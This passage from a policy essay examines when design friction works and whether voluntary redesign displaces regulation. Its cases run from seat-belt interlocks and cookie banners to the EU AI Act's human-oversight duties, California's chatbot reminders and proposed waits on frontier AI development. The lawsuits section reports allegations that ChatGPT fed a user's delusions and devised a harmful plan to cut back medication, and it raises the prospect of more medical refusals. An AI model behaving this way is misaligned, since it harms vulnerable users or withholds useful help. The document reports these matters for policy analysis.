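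In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US safety standards for cars, wanted carmakers to fit air bags or other devices that protect people automatically. When these fell behind schedule, the agency decided to make it harder to drive without a seat belt. From August 1973, new cars had to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts or at least pulled them out a few inches.

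At first the interlock more than doubled seat belt use. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes two surveys of drivers on the road. In both, about 28% of people driving 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light, wore a belt. In 1974 cars with the interlock, 59% wore one in one survey and 67% in the other.

Belt use in these cars then fell as owners disabled the device. In some cars they only had to unplug a connection, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Dyson (1974) explained in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a letter from NHTSA to the House of Representatives, that the standard applied only to new vehicles. Six weeks later Schneider (1974) answered a similar letter about a man who had received a commercial offer for a device to defeat the interlock.

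The interlock also annoyed people who always wore a seat belt. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and the bypass button meant for such cases sometimes failed. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw has said that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the prosecutor who was investigating him fired.

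Congress banned the seat-belt interlock requirement in 1974, and NHTSA deleted it on 29 October, little more than a year after it took effect. Carmakers could still fit interlocks, but they had to provide a reminder that lasted four to eight seconds. In a trial with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

NHTSA had done little testing before it required the interlock. In the one study it had funded, 56% of people in rental cars with an interlock wore belts, against about 50% with only a buzzer, a difference that chance could explain. People rarely tamper with rental cars, so the study missed how easily owners would defeat a buzzer. But NHTSA had some warning, because a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if they owned the car. A vendor that tested its approve button on volunteers, who have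 no releases to ship, could similarly miss how real users would behave.

US seat belt use rose from under 20% in the 1970s to 75% in 2002. The Transportation Research Board attributes most of the increase to state laws and police enforcement, since advertising campaigns had achieved little by themselves. A 1984 federal rule gave carmakers a reason to support belt laws. It required cars to protect occupants automatically, but the government might drop that requirement if states with two-thirds of the population made belts compulsory by a deadline. Carmakers set up an organisation to lobby for these laws. They missed the deadline, but belt laws covered 93% of Americans by 1992.

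Enforcement seems to have mattered too. In 2002, seat belt use was 80% in states where the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69% in the rest. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, so enforcement may not explain the whole gap.

People may still accept compulsion in other forms, even though the interlock failed. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to either interlocks or belt laws by two to one, yet nearly all Americans lived under a belt law 14 years later. But a device that intervenes on every trip gives careful people as much reason to complain as careless ones, whereas a belt law leaves the car usable and punishes some of the people who break it.

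A regulator could treat code review the same way by leaving the approve button as it is and auditing a sample of approved changes. Skipping review saves Firm A €104,000 a year, so if an annual audit always caught this, the fine would have to be more than €104,000 to deter it.

### From cookies to consent banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a person's browser to recognise the browser later. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. An advertising company whose content appears on thousands of sites can also use them to follow a person from one site to the next. These "third-party" cookies work without any action by the user, and in the 1990s the main browsers accepted them by default.

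In 2001 Lynette Millett, Batya Friedman and Edward Felten, researchers in value sensitive design, judged how successive versions of the two leading browsers handled cookies against the conditions for informed consent, such as telling people what will happen and letting them refuse. The browsers had improved, but users who asked for a warning about each cookie were interrupted repeatedly. Friedman, Felten and Daniel Howe then built a prototype for the open-source browser Mozilla, with a panel at the edge of the window that displayed cookies as sites set them.

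The panel was a thoughtful way to interrupt people less often. But it did not reduce what advertisers earned from tracking, and tracking stayed on by default. In 2013 Mozilla planned to block many third-party cookies in its Firefox browser, but postponed the change amid protests from advertisers. It did not turn on such blocking for everyone until 2019.

From 2011, people could set Firefox to send every website a "Do Not Track" request, but US law did not require sites to comply, and few did. Advertisers tolerated the request only while few people made it. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that Internet Explorer would send it by default, they objected that it no longer reflected a user's choice. The group writing a technical standard for Do Not Track gave up in January 2019.

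A very similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better with legal backing. It lets users tell each site not to sell or share their data, and California treats it as a binding opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including one that it had ignored the signal. A California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

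European law instead required sites to get people's consent, and set a stricter standard in 2018. But it let the sites design the question, and they earned more when people agreed. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used common consent software, and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal conditions they checked. In a related experiment, people consented 22 to 23 percentage points more often when the first screen had no refuse button.

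The law added friction, but sites put it in the way of people who wanted to refuse cookies. In January 2022 France's data protection regulator announced a €150 million fine against Google for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and within months Google introduced a "Reject all" button in Europe. An AI vendor required to "support careful review" would have similar freedom to decide where the friction falls until a regulator examined its interface.

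### Apple's prompt and Google's retreat

From April 2021, Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. It did not need to persuade advertisers to accept the change. Jacobs and colleagues note that Apple intended to ban apps that tracked people without permission. People can answer the prompt with one tap, so it adds hardly any effort. The requirement is strong because it changes the default, so that an app can't access the identifier advertisers had relied on unless the user gives permission.

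Estimates of how many people agreed depend on which apps and users they include. Flurry, an analytics company, put the figure at about 25% worldwide a year after the launch. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, put it at about 46% of people who saw the prompt.

Apple's prompt hurt advertisers. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, in research with Meta, estimated that losing data from other companies' apps and sites would raise the median cost of winning a customer from about $44 to $60 for advertisers on Meta's services. Their experiment removed all such data, whereas Apple's prompt removed only some. Guy Aridor and colleagues studied the prompt itself and found large falls in revenue at online shops that had depended most on Meta's advertising. Meta told investors to expect the change to cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Its revenue fell by 1% that year and rose by 16% the next, so the largest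 company affected adapted fairly quickly.

Some evidence suggests that the change also reduced harm to the public. Bo Bian and colleagues found that complaints of financial fraud fell afterwards in areas with many iPhone users, by about 3% for each 10% increase in their share of the population. This evidence is indirect because it compares neighbourhoods rather than people who accepted or refused, but few studies of any redesign measure harm at all.

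Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple stopped apps from reading the phone's advertising identifier without permission. They found about as much tracking code as before. A few apps got round the rule by computing a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics, which Apple forbids.

Apple's motives were mixed. It sells advertising in its App Store, and it did not show the same prompt in its own apps, because it defines tracking as combining data from different companies. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that Apple had needlessly burdened other companies in pursuing it. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million that December. Apple's self-interest may explain why the prompt lasted, and it does not make the prompt worse for privacy. Apple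 gets most of its income from devices and services other than advertising, so other companies bore most of the cost.

Google had more to lose, since most of its revenue comes from advertising. In January 2020 it promised to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the browser most people use, within two years. It postponed the removal three times, replaced it in July 2024 with a plan to let users choose through a new prompt, and dropped that plan too in April 2025. Google's income is only part of the explanation, because Britain's competition regulator had also worried that, without the cookies, Google would still know plenty about its own users while rival advertisers lost their main source of data.

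If the platform where Firms A and B store their code charges a fixed fee for each engineer, it loses little by locking the approve button. If it also sells a coding agent and earns money on every merged change, the lock reduces its income. It might then exempt its own agent from the lock, and a competition regulator would have good reason to object.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include software for choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like machinery. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much, or automatically, on what a system produces.

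Awareness is a modest goal, which a supplier might try to meet with a training slide about automation bias or by making users record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Only the second approach resembles the designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also warned that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

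For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, border control, migration and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most damage.

Suppliers pay to design the oversight, and the organisations that use the system pay for the staff time. A supplier can avoid both costs by arguing that its system only performs a narrow or preparatory task, which the Act may exempt. Ordinary coding agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not require the lock at Firm A.

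These duties have not yet started. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That argument has some merit, because a standard could turn "remain aware" into something an inspector can test. But a company that had already paid for better oversight must now bear that cost for another 16 months or more before its rivals have to do the same.

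### Reminders every three hours

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, goes further by specifying the friction itself. It covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and meet people's social needs. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder tells the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

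The reminder costs operators little and is easy to avoid. A teenager who talks to a chatbot ten times a day for 20 minutes each time spends more than three hours with it and may never see the reminder. The condition about knowing a user's age also gives operators a reason not to find out, although other laws may encourage them to.

There is little public evidence on whether these reminders change behaviour. From July 2027, operators must send the state annual reports that count referrals to crisis services. These counts will be useful, but they will not show whether users took breaks.

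A test of pop-up messages on a real gambling website, reported by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths in 2015, offers a rough comparison. The messages appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A simple message led 0.67% of players to stop immediately, and a fuller one, which mentioned how few people play for that long, led 1.39% to stop. Nearly everyone kept playing in both cases. Chatting differs from gambling, and a reminder could also influence someone who stops half an hour later. Still, a message every three hours is unlikely to do much for the heaviest users.

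SB 243 may have more influence through the courts. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed minimum matters because few people would otherwise hire a lawyer over a small harm that is hard to value.

### Lawsuits over chatbot design

Plaintiffs can sue over a design even if no legislature has addressed the problem. They commonly argue that a chatbot is a defective product and that a practical alternative design would have been safer. A court must first accept that a chatbot can be a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

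OpenAI faced many lawsuits by late 2026. Eight states sued it in October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that they used the same outside lawyers and that their complaints shared large identical passages. Many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints at about the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

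Whether these cases would lead to better design depends on what the plaintiffs object to. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a complaint that OpenAI puts engagement before safety and that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband. If courts accept arguments like these, keeping a chatbot agreeable becomes more expensive. The parents in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* instead object to a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. OpenAI could respond by making ChatGPT refuse more medical questions, which would protect some people but leave others without useful advice.

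Liability also works only when the maker expects to pay. Full review would pay for itself only if Firm A expected to bear more than a fifth of outsiders' losses, but someone whose data leaks may never learn which firm leaked it. Some structural harms have no suitable plaintiff. If AI-made falsehoods make everyone a little less willing to trust what they read, no single reader has lost enough to sue, and nobody could trace the loss to one product.

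There is disagreement over whether following safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits. Liccardo, a member of Congress, has proposed that a federal centre identify the AI models that meet the industry's best safety practice. Their makers would be shielded from state-law liability for the type of risk concerned, and the centre would raise its standard as practice improved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead wants regulation in addition to existing liability, with no protection for a company merely because it complied (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

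A safe harbour like Liccardo's would give firms a strong reason to adopt an approved design but little reason to check whether it works. If the lock on the approve button earned Firm A immunity, the firm would keep the lock even after its engineers started pasting in the same sentence every time. It would be better to make immunity depend on results, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch.

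### A compulsory wait between AI models

Friction can apply to AI developers as well as to users. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about AI that increasingly helps to build its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress and wrote that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

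*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time the company could not use the new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Like a cap on submissions, the wait does not lose its effect as people get used to it.

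Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that the company would continue its research while it waited, using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also estimated the effect of the wait. The table gives both sets of results.

| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60-day wait or longer |
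|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the last column are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Gould and Bostock's figure is for 60 days. Both analyses use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

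Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would add about four months. That is a reason to want a longer wait or further measures, but that time could still be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Amodei called the shorter wait a small first step that Anthropic may extend. Häggström considers it hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

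Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A company can therefore make a large competitive sacrifice that hardly slows the field.

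Amodei thinks voluntary steps spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A redesign could plausibly survive this way without a law, although the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the story. This probably works best for practices that cost little. For the rest, Amodei wants legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and that no new law had followed by early December.

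### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which fall more heavily on a small company if the law covers it. A wait that applies only to significantly more capable frontier models would hardly affect a business that adapts small ones. It would mostly slow the leaders, and a follower whose model only matched theirs might not have to wait at all. But a badly drafted threshold could cover smaller firms, and safety advocates would want some of them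 covered, because people can download certain small models and remove their safeguards.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, which it did in November. As with Apple's prompt, a company's stake in a rule is a reason for someone else to write and enforce it, but weak evidence about whether the rule would work.

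Developers abroad are a harder problem, because a US law would not bind a Chinese laboratory working in China. If such a laboratory were eight months behind the US leaders and kept its pace, a rule that delayed US companies by four months would halve the gap. Those companies would press for an end to the rule long before the gap closed. In 1974, every carmaker selling in the United States had to fit the seat-belt interlock, wherever it built its cars. A government can likewise set conditions for AI products sold in its market, but it has much less control over how a foreign company uses an unreleased model in its own research.

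Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as by restricting its access to advanced chips. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If a few extra months are enough, one country can slow down alone without losing its lead. If the work takes years, both countries need inspectors during the waiting period who can tell which model a laboratory's researchers are using.

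## Whether redesign displaces or prepares wider reform

Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, and Amodei hopes that a law will follow. But a voluntary measure could make a law less likely if voters and politicians conclude that companies already have the problem under control. Behavioural scientists have debated whether this happens with climate change and pensions, and several teams have tested it.

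### The i-frame and the s-frame

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, divide remedies for social problems into two groups. I-frame remedies ("i" for individual) help fallible people do better under existing rules, for example with an electricity bill that compares a household's use with its neighbours'. S-frame remedies ("s" for system) change the rules, as a carbon tax does by charging for emissions. Chater and Loewenstein had worked mostly on i-frame remedies, but they now think this was a mistake, because the results were modest and the work drew attention and support away from changing the system.

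They admit that the boundary between i-frame and s-frame remedies is blurred, as AI products illustrate. The locked approve button imposes a new rule on an engineer at Firm A but doesn't change the firm's own incentives. As long as Firm A can switch the lock off, the lock is an i-frame remedy, with the firm as the individual. It becomes an s-frame remedy if a law or the code platform imposes it on both firms.

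Feenberg's criticism was that mediation theory neglects market pressure. Chater and Loewenstein's charge goes further, since it implies that a redesign can make the pressure harder to remove. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. I-frame remedies do little about problems that the system causes.
2. When an i-frame remedy is on offer, people support s-frame reform less.
3. That loss of support prevents or delays reform.
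4. So i-frame remedies can do more harm than good.

### How much i-frame remedies achieve

The first premise is well supported for nudges. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos analysed all 126 trials run by two large US "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. The average nudge changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

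A nudge can change behaviour yet do little to solve the underlying problem. In Switzerland, more than 85% of people whose supplier put them on a more expensive green electricity tariff by default stayed on it for years. But as Chater and Loewenstein point out, the supplier was mainly assigning existing green power to different customers. Automatic enrolment raised participation in British workplace pensions, but many people now save at a low default rate and wrongly believe they are saving enough.

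The premise applies only partly to AI products. Many of the nudge units' trials changed the wording of a letter or an email, and an AI tutor that withholds answers is a much stronger intervention. When the risk is the sum of separate harms to users, redesigning one product can also remove that product's share, even if the wider system doesn't change. The premise fits better when the risk depends mainly on the least careful company.

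### The carbon-tax experiments

In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, co-author of *Nudge*, complained that the only reference anyone gave for the second premise was a newspaper opinion piece. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein write in their blog post *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this remark led them to test the premise. They published six experiments in 2019.

In the first study, 201 people recruited online read about a nudge that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Participants then imagined they were policymakers. Half could choose the tax or nothing, and the other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge, but support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower when the nudge was available.

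| Experiment | Support for the tax alone, or when asked about first | Support when the nudge was also available, or came first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| Tax described as more costly | 45.0% | 26.0% |
| Same tax, but with a pension nudge | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76.3% | 59.0% |
| Last experiment, no extra information | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| Last experiment, after learning that the nudge does little | 69.5% | 71.5% |

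The pension result rules out the explanation that people are simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The result among graduates matters because over half of them had worked in jobs that influenced public policy.

As the last row shows, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the nudge would have only a small total impact and that most emissions came from other sources. Their support for the tax was 11 points higher than that of people who saw the nudge first without this information, and their support for the nudge was not detectably lower. Telling people that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well.

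The size of the effect is uncertain. Support fell by only about eight points in a larger repeat of the first experiment and by nine points in the last experiment, and either fall could be due to chance. The decisions were also hypothetical. Still, the six experiments together give decent evidence that a cheap remedy can reduce support for a costly one when people consider them side by side.

### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

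In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that individual and systemic remedies compete for people's limited attention. In their experiments, people who had just read about individual remedies suggested more of them when asked for ideas, and placed more responsibility on individuals. In an earlier field experiment in Japan, Seth Werfel found that households that had to report their own energy saving became less supportive of a carbon tax.

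In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) first showed 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students ten climate policies, in different mixtures of individual and systemic. They then showed a broader sample of about 620 Australians either eight individual policies, eight systemic ones or a science quiz. Support for systemic policies did not detectably depend on what people had seen.

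This is not a direct replication of the carbon-tax experiments, because nobody was deciding on a tax when a nudge was also available. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Australians and Iranians may also be less inclined than Americans to see the two kinds of policy as rivals. Other studies have found no effect or a reversal. In one, recalling past green behaviour lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people considered how that behaviour fitted their values. A 2019 meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that, on average, green behaviour only slightly reduced support for policy.

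The second premise therefore holds in some settings but not as a general rule. Several commentaries published with Chater and Loewenstein's article made this point, and added that individual remedies can build support for reform or help it work. Another reply, *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, accepts the article's criticism and blames neoliberalism for the focus on individuals. Thaler and Cass Sunstein answered that British and American pension reforms combined individual and systemic measures. They did, but Chater and Loewenstein respond that requiring British employers to provide a pension mattered far more than enrolling workers by default.

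Evidence about AI is indirect. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people who trust AI more may want less government intervention. These are correlations, but they suggest that redesign could unintentionally weaken demand for a law by making AI feel safer. Some loss of demand is reasonable if a product really is safer. The danger is that a feature such as a break reminder may reassure people more than it protects them.

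### Voluntary measures as a shield

Critics suspect that AI companies use ethics principles and safety features to hold off regulation, which some call "ethics washing". The best evidence that companies do such things comes from other industries. BP promoted the personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people filled in its online calculator in 2004. Drinks and packaging companies funded the Keep America Beautiful campaign, which told Americans that "people start pollution". Their industries also lobbied against bans and taxes on plastic. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, an extract from Chater and Loewenstein's later book, returns to the Keep America Beautiful campaign.

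Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether the strategy works on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Depending on the version, companies promised 30% or 70% recycled content, and half or all of the industry took part. Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups.

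In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), the number of companies taking part mattered more than what they promised. Supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4% when it adopted a strong one. These are simulated contests rather than actual laws, but they support the third premise. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* also supports it, with a theoretical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

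This evidence doesn't prove that AI companies have the same motive. Deng and colleagues found that leaders are more willing to fund responsible AI work when they expect regulation, but that is equally consistent with preparing to comply with it and trying to avoid it. The leading companies' White House accord in September has the industry-wide participation that worked best in Malhotra's experiments. But Congress rarely passes a law within three months, so its inaction since then is weak evidence that the accord prevented legislation. Amodei has also asked for binding rules that would go well beyond Anthropic's voluntary wait.

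Even a self-serving redesign can leave the public better off. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a law that makes Firms A and B review every change, which would save outsiders €20,000 a week and cost Firm A €2,000. Firm A then voluntarily locks its riskiest changes and catches one of its two weekly faults. This costs the firm €100 a week and saves outsiders €5,000.

| Chance of the law after Firm A adds the lock | Firm A's expected weekly cost | Outsiders' expected weekly saving |
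|---|---|---|
| No lock, 50% | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| 50% | €1,050 | €12,500 |
| 40% | €860 | €11,000 |
| 20% | €480 | €8,000 |

If the chance of the law falls to 40%, both the firm and outsiders gain. Outsiders lose only if it falls below 33%. A lock that saved outsiders €10,000 a week could not leave them worse off on average, even if it reduced the chance of the law to zero. The example also assumes that the law would work, and some laws, such as the seat-belt interlock requirement, do not.

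### From voluntary design to legal requirement

Automatic enrolment in pensions began as a voluntary design and became a legal requirement. In the 1990s some American employers started to enrol new staff in the company savings plan unless they opted out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied one of these companies in 2001 and found that many more people joined the plan, but some saved less than they would have otherwise because they stayed at the low default rate. Congress encouraged automatic enrolment in 2006, and a law passed in 2022 requires most new plans to use it from 2025. The law also requires contributions to start at 3% of pay or more and rise each year to at least 10%, which reduces the problem that Madrian and Shea found.

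Lawmakers therefore got a working design from the voluntary period and saw a flaw in it. But the process took more than 20 years, and the American law still does not require employers to offer a plan. Chater and Loewenstein note that US retirement saving was stagnant a decade after the 2006 reform. Nobody can tell whether Congress would have done more if automatic enrolment had not been available.

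A working redesign can help AI regulators in a similar way. EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's oversight duties after the European Commission argued that technical standards were not ready. The people writing those standards could specify a design that has already reduced overreliance in a trial. A redesign can also make a law cheaper to obey. If a tool made proper review quick enough to pay for itself, Firm A would have no financial reason to oppose a law requiring such review.

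Courts can also use a redesign as evidence. If Firm B keeps one-click approval and leaks someone's data, the victim can point to Firm A's lock to show that a safer design was practical. A firm's own later improvements are less useful to plaintiffs because US federal courts generally do not accept them as proof that the earlier design was defective. The courts may still admit these improvements to show that a change was feasible if the firm denies it.

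Regulators should still be careful about who supplies the evidence. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) models when companies seek stricter standards for their own products and shows how they can get those standards by choosing what scientific information to provide. A vendor that sells a locked approve button would benefit from a law requiring one, so someone else should test the button before such a law is passed.

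### When each effect is likelier

A redesign is more likely to displace a law when it appears to solve the same problem and every major company adopts it. If all the leading AI companies agreed to add break reminders, that might well reduce support for stricter rules on chatbots, even if hardly anyone took a break. Publishing how few people took breaks would probably limit the loss of support, since accurate information about the nudge restored support for the carbon tax.

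A redesign is more likely to prepare the way for a law when only some companies adopt it, because those companies then have a reason to want a law that binds the rest. At the prices that made review a prisoner's dilemma, Firm A loses €500 a week by reviewing alone and gains €1,000 if a law makes Firm B review too. The vendor could strengthen the case for such a law by publishing how many planted flaws reviewers still miss with the lock on and how many firms have switched it off.
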